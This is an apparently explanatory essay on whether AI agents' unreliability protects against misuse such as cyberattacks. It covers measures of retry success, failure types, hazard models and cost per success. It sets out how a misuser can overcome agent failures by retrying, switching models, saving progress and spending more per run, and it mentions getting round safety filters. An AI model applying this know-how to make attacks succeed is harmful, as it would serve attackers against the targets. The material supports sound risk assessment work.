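# Whether an AI agent's unreliability protects against harm: retries, human correction and irreversible steps

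## Why unreliable agents might be safer, and what that depends on

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and acting on the results. Companies use agents to work on software, handle customer requests and test computer networks. A misuser, meaning a person who directs an agent towards harm, can use the same abilities. Agents also fail often, especially at long tasks. Some assessments of AI risk count this as protection, on the grounds that a misuser who depends on an agent cannot carry out a long attack if the agent cannot get through it without a mistake. This inference is sound for some harms and badly wrong for others, depending on how the agent fails and what the misuser can do about it.

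### The claim, and a decision that rested on it

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reviewed the evidence on AI risks with advice from more than 100 experts. It found that cyberattacks without human help remained limited because AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation, and failed to recover from simple errors unless a person stepped in. Later in 2026, results on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks, made that statement out of date. But an assessor can apply the same reasoning, that unreliability limits harm, to any model and any type of harm.

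Bengio and colleagues offered the statement as a description and did not use it to promise safety. They also cite, on the same pages, a case from November 2025 in which, according to the AI developer concerned, an attacker automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion and used people for the critical decisions. Largely automated attacks were therefore already happening, even if fully autonomous ones were limited.

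OpenAI went further and used this claim to classify a model. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, reserves the level "High" in cybersecurity for a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* placed the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex below that level because it was not consistent enough. The company had studied past incidents of severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently enough to scale the damage or avoid discovery. In its view, a pattern of even occasional mistakes was incompatible with operations on that scale.

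Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reported that the next model had passed the thresholds for all three skills. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but treated it as High because it could no longer rule that out. It tested consistency with CVE-Bench, which requires a model to find and exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex, which had fallen short, scored 87%, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference was small, about three runs in 102, though the company also weighed other evidence.

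### The view that variable output suits an attacker

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, argue nearly the reverse, because failures harm defenders more than attackers. When a defender uses AI to detect attacks, a false alarm disrupts normal work and a single missed attack can undo the whole defence. Defenders must also check each AI-written security patch before installing it. An attacker can rerun or adjust a failed attack with minimal consequences, or try it on another system, and can therefore adopt a technology while it is still immature. If an agent's output varies between attempts, the attacker can keep the one that works.

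Guo and colleagues also hypothesize that, because of randomness, an attacker and a defender who use similar models on the same software may find different flaws. The attacker could then exploit one set while the defender repairs another. The researchers expect attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, but think the balance may shift back as defenders automate their repairs and build more secure systems.

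Andrew Lohn takes a similar view in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). He writes that attackers can repeat their campaigns until one succeeds, and that a single failure sets them back little unless it alerts the defenders and exposes techniques or infrastructure. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, applies the point to evaluations in *When Success Rates Mislead*. It says a low success rate can look like a lack of capability when repeated attempts would complete the task at an affordable cost. Even Bengio and colleagues note that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools without standard methods of quality assurance, and that attackers face no such constraint.

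Most of this is argued from the structure of attack and defence, not from data on how often real attackers retry or how far retrying gets them. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) offers a counterpoint, which it limits to contests where AI agents attacked and defended against live opponents and earned points for keeping services running. It also found that success depended heavily on the kind of weakness. The agents did better at slipping commands past input checks than at exploiting weaknesses in databases, where they did poorly. This matters for the argument about retries because an agent that is poor at one kind of attack may stay poor at it however often someone restarts it.

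### Random slips and systematic deficits

Unreliability comes in at least two kinds, which both positions treat as one. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at a whole task. A *random slip* is a failure that varies from run to run, so the same agent can succeed at the same task on another try. A *systematic deficit* is a failure that recurs on essentially every run because the agent lacks something the task needs, such as knowledge, a tool or the ability to plan far enough ahead.

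The failures that Bengio and colleagues list could be of either kind. An agent that types an irrelevant command may type the right one on another run, but an agent that can never recover from an error has a deficit. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes something close to such a deficit in agents tested on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string. The agents quickly solved puzzles of low to medium complexity but consistently failed those that required long-horizon planning or complex reverse engineering. They tended to succeed on the first try or get stuck, without debugging or changing their approach. If that description is right, a new run at one of the hard puzzles would probably fail for the same reason as the last.

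*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k, which is older, is a fair measure of what an agent can discover in programming, where automatic tests can pick out the one correct answer among many. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k because a customer-service agent has to handle the same request correctly every time.

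For a single task at which every run succeeds independently with probability p, the formulas are short:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

An evaluator who does not know p can estimate both measures from n runs, c of which succeeded. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), and the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 4 successes in 10 runs, for example, pass@3 is 83% and pass^3 is 3%. A benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all its tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the estimates hold only when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones.

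Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task on every run, so its failures are all random. Agent B always succeeds at five of the tasks and always fails at the other five, so its failures are all systematic. If each agent runs each task once, both score 50% on average.

| | One run | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
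| Agent A (random slips) | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Agent B (systematic deficits) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With ten runs per task, Agent A will almost certainly complete every task at least once, while Agent B will still fail the same five. Agent A therefore poses a greater risk of harm on those five tasks, even though the two agents have the same usual headline score.

### One success rate, two users

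Real agents lie between A and B. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as processing a refund or changing a booking. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and the software reset the company's records before every run. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate on a single run, 66.50%, and a pass^20 of 47.53%. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 51.70% on a single run, with a pass^20 of only 10.93% and a pass@20 of 89.35%.

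A business that wants to hand over its refunds needs every run to work, so it would look at the 10.93% and keep its human staff. If the tasks had been harmful and one success at each had been enough, someone misusing the agent would have looked at the 89.35% from the same runs and seen a capable tool. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly 78% of the tasks. It failed all 20 attempts on only about 11% of them, and on the evidence of these runs, unreliability would have stopped a patient user only on those tasks. The tasks were harmless office work, so the percentages do not carry over to any attack. The size of the gap is still a reason to doubt that a business's complaint about an agent is evidence of safety.

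*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes pass@k as an upper bound on success under repeated sampling and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance. Someone assessing misuse would normally start from the upper bound. OpenAI did so for two of its three skills. It scored capture-the-flag challenges by pass@12 and counted a cyber range scenario as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 trials. For the third, consistency, it used the average success of a single run, reasoning that an attacker who needs many attempts spends more and is easier to detect.

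OpenAI and Guo and colleagues disagree about that choice less than they seem to, because they have different attackers in mind. An attacker who tries thousands of poorly defended systems can ignore the failures, but one who targets a single well-guarded system may, as Irregular notes, lose the way in after one failed attempt. Lohn gives two more cases in which one eventual success is not enough. An attacker who wants to stay inside a network may have to break in again each time the defenders find and expel him, and an attacker with a deadline may run out of time before a run succeeds. For these attackers, the relevant measure shifts from pass@k towards pass^k, and unreliability is a real obstacle. An assessor therefore has to describe the harm before choosing the measure.

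### A task of 32 steps

In a hypothetical task of 32 steps, an agent does each step correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and a run succeeds only if all 32 steps are correct. The chance of success is 0.9^32, or about 3.4%, so the agent fails in about 29 runs out of 30.

The 3.4% alone doesn't show how much protection unreliability gives, because the 0.9 can mean two things. The agent may have an independent 10% chance of a random slip each time it attempts a step. A misuser whose run fails can then start again with another 3.4% chance of success. Or one step in ten, across many tasks of this type, may be of a kind that the agent cannot do at all. In that case, 3.4% is the share of 32-step tasks that contain no such step, and the agent completes those tasks every time and never completes the others.

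An evaluator who ran the agent once on each of 1,000 such tasks would expect about 34 successes whether its failures were random slips or systematic deficits. Rerunning the 966 failed tasks would produce more successes if the failures were random, but none if they were systematic.

The calculation also assumes that the agent works alone, that no step does lasting damage to the attempt, and that the agent stays as it is. A judgement about a particular harm has to replace these assumptions with answers to five questions:

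1. Are the failures random slips or systematic deficits?
2. Where they are random, what do more runs, or longer ones, cost the misuser, including the cost of recognising a success?
3. How much can a person add by repairing a failed step, so that the agent can go on from there instead of starting again at step one?
4. At which steps is a failure final, or likely to alert somebody who can stop the misuser?
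5. If a systematic deficit still stands in the way after all this, how long will it last before a new model or a better set of tools removes it?

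## Testing whether failures are random or systematic

An evaluator can tell random slips from systematic deficits by giving the same agent the same task many times. The test has five steps:

1. Fix the model, the task, the tools, the instructions and the limits on time and spending.
2. Reset the environment before every run, so that nothing left over from one run helps or hinders the next.
3. Run the agent on every task the same number of times, and spread the runs over several days.
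4. Judge every run with the same checker, and note separately any run that ended in a refusal, a timeout or a broken server.
5. Sort the tasks into those the agent always solved, those it never solved, and mixed-outcome tasks, where it succeeded on some runs and failed on others.

Retries help a misuser on tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Tasks that it never solved may reveal a systematic deficit, but confirming that takes many runs. The third step guards against treating related runs as independent evidence. Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that runs launched together may share a faulty server or produce nearly identical output. Ten such runs carry less information than ten separate ones.

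The average success rate is no substitute for sorting failures into random and systematic ones, as the comparison of Agents A and B showed. If both had averaged 30% instead of 50%, ten runs would have given A a 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%, chance of at least one success on every task, while B would still have succeeded on only 30% of tasks.

### What three runs per task showed

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, sorted the public records of Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in ordinary and professional software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. A typical task takes about 20 turns of tool use. The records cover 22 models with three runs per task, and 2,286 model-task pairs had all three runs.

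| Outcome of three runs | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 286 | 12.5% |
| Mixed | 515 | 22.5% |
| Always failed | 1,485 | 65.0% |

The success rate across all these runs was about 24%. If every pair had that chance on each run, about 54% of pairs would have been mixed and 45% would have failed all three times. The actual outcomes were much more lopsided, and about 85% of failed runs came from pairs that never succeeded. For most failures in this data, two more tries therefore made no difference.

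Grok 4 Fast and o3 both succeeded on about 19% of runs, but o3 was more consistent. Over three runs per task, Grok 4 Fast solved more of the tasks at least once (33.0% against 26.8%), while o3 solved more of them all three times (10.3% against 5.7%). A misuser with time to retry would therefore prefer Grok 4 Fast, although a business would prefer o3.

Lee also found that weaker models tended to be less consistent on the tasks they could solve. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the set, was inconsistent on 47% of the tasks it solved at least once, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest, was inconsistent on all of those it solved. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

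### Why a fresh run can escape a failing one

Lee used the mixed pairs to study what goes wrong when a model fails at a task it can do. For each task, he listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used. He scored every run by its overlap with that list, on a scale from 0 to 1. To avoid circularity, he left out successes by models from the same family as the one he was scoring. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task.

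The difference was too small to detect halfway through the runs and became clear only towards the end. After a call to a tool off the list, the chance that the next call was also off the list rose by 22.7 percentage points, against a base rate of 18.1%. In one example, the model GLM-4.6 had to create a project milestone on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One run finished in six steps. Another began with the same five steps, but at the sixth it picked a different tool for fetching a web page. It then made 32 more off-list calls and never wrote the file it needed.

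A language model chooses each action based on everything in the run so far, including its own mistakes. This is probably why one error leads to more. It is also why a restart can help, since a new run begins without those mistakes. Steps within a run can therefore depend heavily on one another while separate runs remain independent, and the formula for pass@k only requires the runs to be independent. Compounding errors make a single run less likely to succeed, but they do not stop a misuser from starting again.

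Retrying a failed tool within the same run was not associated with success, since agents did so after about 47% of errors in both successful and failed runs. Lee estimates that a monitor that restarted the third of runs with the lowest overlap, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee calculated this from existing records, assuming that restarted runs would reach the overlap typical of successful ones.

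The causal explanation is less certain than the sorting. Unusual tool use may be partly a symptom of a run that is already going wrong. Lee accepts that some unmeasured feature of a run could affect both its tool use and its outcome, and proposes an experiment that splits runs midway and steers only one branch back to the usual tools. Even without that experiment, we know that fresh runs sometimes succeed, because 515 pairs contain both a success and a failure.

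### Current models

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) provides counts for models from late 2026. The benchmark has 250 tasks in which an agent must find and repair security flaws in real software. The agent receives the code and a description of the threats to it, but no hint of what the flaw is or where it is. A repair passes if it blocks the attack and leaves the software working. Eleven agents each attempted every task four times.

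| Model | Always solved | Mixed | Never solved | Average success | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 132 | 66 | 52 | 67.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 44 | 68 | 64.2% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92 | 92 | 66 | 57.6% | 73.6% |

GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the 11 models and gained little from retries. About three quarters of its failed attempts were on tasks it never solved. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's average success rate was almost seven points lower, but it solved slightly more tasks within four attempts. Ranking these two models by average success would therefore give the wrong order for a misuser who is willing to retry.

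A systematic deficit is specific to one model with one set of tools, so a misuser who can switch models faces only the deficits that the models share. GPT-6 Astra never solved 68 of the 250 tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 of those at least once. GPT-6 Astra solved 17 of the tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Only 20 tasks were never solved by any of the 11 agents.

Some "never solved" tasks may not reflect inability. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if the model's provider declined the request, for instance because a safety filter blocked it. Such a filter may protect against misuse, but an assessor has to judge it as a safeguard that somebody might get around, separately from evidence about what the model can do. The attempts also had a one-hour limit, and a failure caused by a limit may disappear with a larger budget.

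The tasks are defensive, so the counts do not apply to attacks. Repair is arguably harder to get right than an attack, because the agent must fix every vulnerable place while an attacker needs only one.

### How little a few failures prove

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent run, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate after n failures in n runs:

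upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With any success rate above the bound, a row of n failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For more than about 20 runs, 3/n is a good approximation. Three failures, the most that any Toolathlon pair could have, are compatible with an agent that succeeds more often than not. Even ten failures are compatible with a success rate of one in four.

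An evaluator needs to run many more tries than the misuser can make. If n runs all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as the 95% upper confidence bound, and at that rate a misuser who makes n tries has a 95% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that a misuser who can make k tries has at most a 10% chance of succeeding, an evaluator needs k × ln(0.05)/ln(0.9) failed runs, or about 28 times k, with no successes. For a misuser with ten tries, that is about 284 failed runs on a single task.

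The bound also assumes that the evaluator chose the task before seeing any results. Sorting a large benchmark's tasks by their results breaks this assumption, because bad luck alone puts some solvable tasks in the never-solved group. Of 100 tasks with a 20% success rate, about 51 would fail three runs out of three. So the share of Toolathlon pairs with systematic deficits is lower than the 65% that always failed, by an unknown amount. Evaluators can correct for this by running the never-solved tasks again and applying the bound only to the new runs. Ten more runs would produce at least one success on all but five or six of those 51 tasks.

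This is expensive for long tasks, and evaluators often have only a few runs of each. Several researchers have therefore looked for indirect evidence in how success rates fall as tasks get longer.

### The half-life model

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, measures how long skilled people take to complete its tasks, most of them in software. It then estimates the task length at which a given agent succeeds half the time, called the agent's 50% time horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the way success declines around that point. In his model an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task is always the same, however far it has come. The minutes are those a person would need, whatever the agent's own speed. The chance of completing a task of length t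 is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the agent's half-life and equals its 50% time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance at one day's work has a 25% chance at two days' work. The hypothetical 32-step task, with a 90% chance of success at each step, fits the formula with a half-life of about 6.6 steps.

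If a long task is a chain of subtasks, each with its own independent risk of failure, and the agent must complete them all, its chance of success falls exponentially as the task gets longer. An exponential curve therefore suggests independent slips. It would also mean that agents seldom recover from their mistakes. The formula predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life, the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He claimed only that something like a constant hazard was roughly true of these tasks, and called the evidence for the mechanism indirect.

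### A hazard that seems to decline

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to the half-life model. Written in terms of the half-life, the curve is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

The shape parameter κ (kappa) describes how the hazard changes as a task goes on. When κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to the half-life model. The hazard falls when κ is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. He wrote that a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but he was convinced because every model's estimate was significantly below 1. The values for agents clustered around 0.6 and changed little as models improved, while the value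 for people was about 0.37.

The difference matters most for long tasks. With the same half-life T, the three shapes give these success rates:

| Task length | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Agents (κ = 0.6) | People (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T/4 | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2T | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4T | 6% | 20% | 31% |

At four half-lives, an agent with κ = 0.6 succeeds about three times as often as the constant-hazard model predicts. Anyone who used that model to argue that an attack was too long for an agent would have overstated the protection. Retries widen the gap in percentage points. If every task of this length had the same chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten runs would be 48% under a constant hazard and 90% with κ = 0.6.

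As with the 32-step task, the 20% could be the share of tasks that the agent always solves. If so, running each task ten times would still solve only 20% of them. The fitted curve is the same whether failures are random or systematic.

Extrapolating to very short or very long tasks is also unsafe because the Weibull curve and METR's own log-logistic curve diverge there. The task length at which an agent would succeed 99% of the time is 20 times shorter under the Weibull. The log-logistic fits the data slightly better, but Ord concludes that we can't tell from the data which curve is right.

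### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

A declining hazard may mean that agents become less likely to fail as they settle into a task, which would be good news, but it can also result from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the hazard is constant within every task. The average success rate is 55% for two-hour tasks, 38% for four-hour tasks, 31% for six-hour tasks and 25% for eight-hour tasks. If these rates are read as a single survival curve, the chance of failing is 45% in the first two hours, 29% in the next two, then 21%, then 17%. The hazard seems to fall because the successes at longer task lengths come almost entirely from easy tasks.

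Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025. There is good reason to take it seriously, because Moss (2026) found in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. Zhao then proved that any Weibull curve with κ at or below 1 can arise from tasks that each have a constant hazard, if the hazards differ enough between tasks. Zhao also proved that the same curve can arise from tasks in which the hazard rises. No amount of data with one run per task can rule out these explanations.

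Under some assumptions, repeated runs can show whether the hazard stays constant during a task. If it does, running a two-hour task twice exposes the agent to as much risk as running an equally difficult four-hour task once, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run does. In the example above, both are 38%. If the hazard fell during a task, the third and fourth hours would be safer than a second pass through the first two, so both short runs would be less likely to succeed than the single long one. If the hazard rose, they would be more likely to.

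Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs, which come in two partly overlapping releases. In the analyses he counts as evidence, no model's 95% interval was entirely on the side of a declining hazard. For the five leading models in the older release, the intervals were entirely on the side of a rising hazard. That would fit Lee's account, in which errors make further errors more likely, but it would also fit tasks whose difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. The newer release is less clear. Nine of ten leading models showed the same result in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured.

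The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task continued for two more hours. METR's data cannot confirm either assumption. Zhao also warns that failing to find a declining hazard does not show that there is none. But his result does show that an agent's behaviour within a task cannot be inferred from the shape of the curve.

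For judging misuse, agreement between runs matters more than the direction of the hazard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. In 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same result. If success depended only on task length and each run were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of pairs. So a model's first result on one of these tasks helps a good deal in predicting its next.

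GPT-5.2 had the longest time horizon in Zhao's data, about 17 hours. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success on every task of that length, a second run would raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to 75%. The agreement between its runs implies a rise to only about 55%, or about 61% at the end of Zhao's interval most favourable to retries. This suggests that most of its failures at that length are systematic, but the estimate depends on Zhao's fitted curve, and any fault shared between runs would inflate their agreement.

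Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite for one model, Qwen3.8-27B, which had mixed outcomes on roughly 78% of their simulated business tasks. The share of random failures varies so much between models and types of task that an assessor has to measure it on tasks similar to those that could cause the harm in question.

### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took a different route to a similar question. They wanted to know whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting inconsistently, and they split each model's error into two parts:

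error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour over many samples of the same task. Variance is the scatter of individual samples around that average. The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of total error that comes from variance.

When each run either passes or fails, an agent that succeeds with probability p has an error of 1 − p, made up of (1 − p)² bias and p(1 − p) variance. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time on every task has an error of 0.70, of which 0.49 is bias and 0.21 is variance. An agent that always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the rest has the same average error, but all of it is bias. In this simple case, variance corresponds to random slips and is zero on any task the agent always or never solves.

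Hägele and colleagues used richer measures to test Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, questions about the model's own conduct, and SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software bugs. For the multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities a model gave each answer. For SWE-bench, they recorded which of the software's automatic tests each attempted fix passed.

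In every setting, the variance share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split samples of the same question at the median length. The longer half had a higher variance share, although it was about as accurate. Model size had a less predictable effect. Larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose, and the results were noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged.

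A variance share that rises with task length does not show that retries become more useful on longer tasks, because a model can fail in a different way every time. For example, an agent might be fixing a bug that has two automatic tests, and each fix might pass one test or the other with equal chance but never both. Half of the agent's error would be variance, yet no number of retries would solve the task. The variance share measures how much the failures differ from one another, not whether any run succeeds, which is what matters to a misuser. This may be why the variance share can rise even though runs agree strongly in METR's data, which record only success or failure.

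The paper soon drew criticism on the discussion site LessWrong, where the user RobertM argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the technical definition of incoherence was uninteresting, and that the paper and its publicity switched between that definition and the ordinary meaning of the word. A model can make very few errors and still score as highly incoherent if those errors are scattered. In the comments, the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact term, and revised their blog post. They stood by the link between longer tasks and a higher variance share, which they called "extremely robust".

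*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* accepts the correlation but disputes the conclusion drawn from it about models. For many questions, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to more different answers than a short one can. Longer samples would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them, and splitting samples of the same question at the median does not remove that effect. This objection seems sound for multiple-choice questions, but it applies less obviously to the software tasks, which showed the same pattern without a fixed list of answers.

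A further post, *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that one number combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of information it had at the start, never look for information it needed, or weigh everything correctly and still choose badly. The post predicts that the first cause will dominate in long runs, but gives no data to support this. It also proposes a way to tell the causes apart. An evaluator can apply it to any task that an agent never solves by repeating the run with the missing information put back just before the decision, or with an explicit prompt to ask for more. If the agent then succeeds, the failure came from a gap that a person could fill, and even a hundred unaided failures would have been little evidence of what the agent can do with help.

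## Pricing retries and longer runs

Someone misusing an agent that fails through random errors can pay for more runs. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p runs on average. If a run costs c on average, a success costs c/p on average. Irregular proposes reporting this *cost per success* alongside success rates. Evaluators can estimate it by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number that succeeded.

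Irregular gives results for a leading model of late 2025 on two of its security challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Many criminals could afford either amount. Successful runs were cheaper because the agent stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing run may continue to its limit. In the second challenge, most of the $965 went to failed runs. If those runs had cost no more than the successful ones, each success would have cost about $172, so a misuser who can recognise a hopeless run early and stop it saves a lot of money.

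The cost per success is an average, and a misuser who spends that amount has about a 63% chance of succeeding. A 95% chance takes about three times as much money, which for the first challenge is 175 runs and about $670.

The estimate is also imprecise when successes are rare. If the 1.7% came from one success in 60 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 0.04% to 8.9%, and the cost per success could be anywhere from $43 to $9,000.

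Averaging over tasks causes a different error. Agents A and B, which both succeeded on half of their runs, have the same pooled cost per success of 2c. For Agent A, 2c is the right price for each task. For Agent B, five tasks cost c each and the other five have no price, because it never succeeded on them. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged a 27% success rate per try across 128 mathematics problems. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have solved 96% of them. The measured rates for each problem imply 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. An assessor should therefore price each task separately.

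When no run succeeds, the cost per success can't be calculated, but the total spent still gives a lower bound. After n failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, so a success costs at least about a third of the total spent. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one that the evaluator abandoned after $2. The lower bound is about $3,300 for the first task and only about 67 cents for the second.

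### Starting again or saving progress

With a success rate of q = 0.9 at each step, the hypothetical 32-step task takes about 29 runs on average. The total number of steps the agent must attempt depends on how soon someone notices a mistake and whether the agent can go back to the last correct step.

If nobody notices a mistake until the end, every run takes all n steps, and the average total is n × q^(−n), or 932 step attempts.

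Suppose instead that the agent notices each mistake at once but has to start again from step one. Let E(n) be the average number of step attempts it needs to complete n steps in a row. It must first complete n − 1 steps and then attempt one more. With probability 1 − q that attempt fails and all the work begins again:

E(n) = E(n−1) + 1 + (1 − q) × E(n)

Rearranging gives E(n) = (E(n−1) + 1)/q. Starting from E(0) = 0, this adds up to

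E(n) = (q^(−n) − 1)/(1 − q)

For 32 steps the result is about 281 step attempts.

If the agent can save its progress after every correct step, it has to repeat only the steps it gets wrong. Each step then takes 1/q attempts on average, so the whole task takes n/q attempts, or about 36.

| Steps in the task | Mistake noticed only at the end | Mistake noticed at once, restart from step one | Progress saved after each step |
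|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 86 | 44 | 18 |
| 32 | 932 | 281 | 36 |
| 64 | 54,000 | 8,500 | 71 |
| 128 | 92 million | 7.2 million | 142 |

The cost of completing a task grows exponentially with the task's length if the agent has to start over after each failure, but only linearly if it can save its progress. An agent that completes 3% of its runs at a long task could therefore be far from useful to someone who wants to misuse it, or very close to useful, depending on whether it can save its progress.

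Saving progress is only useful if the agent knows that the last step was correct. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, replaced that knowledge with a vote. Their system gives each step to a fresh copy of a model, which sees only what it needs for that step, and samples answers until one of them leads every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability q, and all its wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the vote picks the right answer with probability

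1/(1 + ((1 − q)/q)^k)

With q = 0.9 and a lead of three votes, each step is correct 99.86% of the time. An agent could then complete the 32-step task with 96% probability in about 120 step attempts, without any feedback on whether a step was correct. The lead it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. Leading models working alone had usually failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves. Using relatively small models, the voting system completed a version with more than a million moves without an error.

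The puzzle suits the method unusually well because it comes already divided into equal steps, unlike most real tasks, and the researchers took that division as given. The method also requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one at any step. If a wrong answer is consistently more likely at one step, adding votes makes the method more likely to choose it.

### Spending more on each run

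A misuser can let each run continue for longer instead of starting more runs. Evaluators limit runs by turns or by tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies measure and charge for text. Until late 2025 these limits made little difference in cybersecurity, because agents stopped making progress well before they reached them.

That had changed by March 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study with Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. It describes tests of models released through November 2025 on part of each organisation's private set of challenges. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed a run's history to fit what the model could read at once.

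Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The runs were still cheap. AISI's cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few close to $100.

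On the difficult challenges, the cost per success fell and then rose as the budget per run grew. Almost no run succeeds on a very small budget, so nearly all the money is wasted. When the budget is very large, the extra money mostly prolongs runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or chosen an approach that won't work. A misuser minimizes the cost per success by continuing a run for as long as another dollar spent on it is more likely to bring success than a dollar spent on fresh runs.

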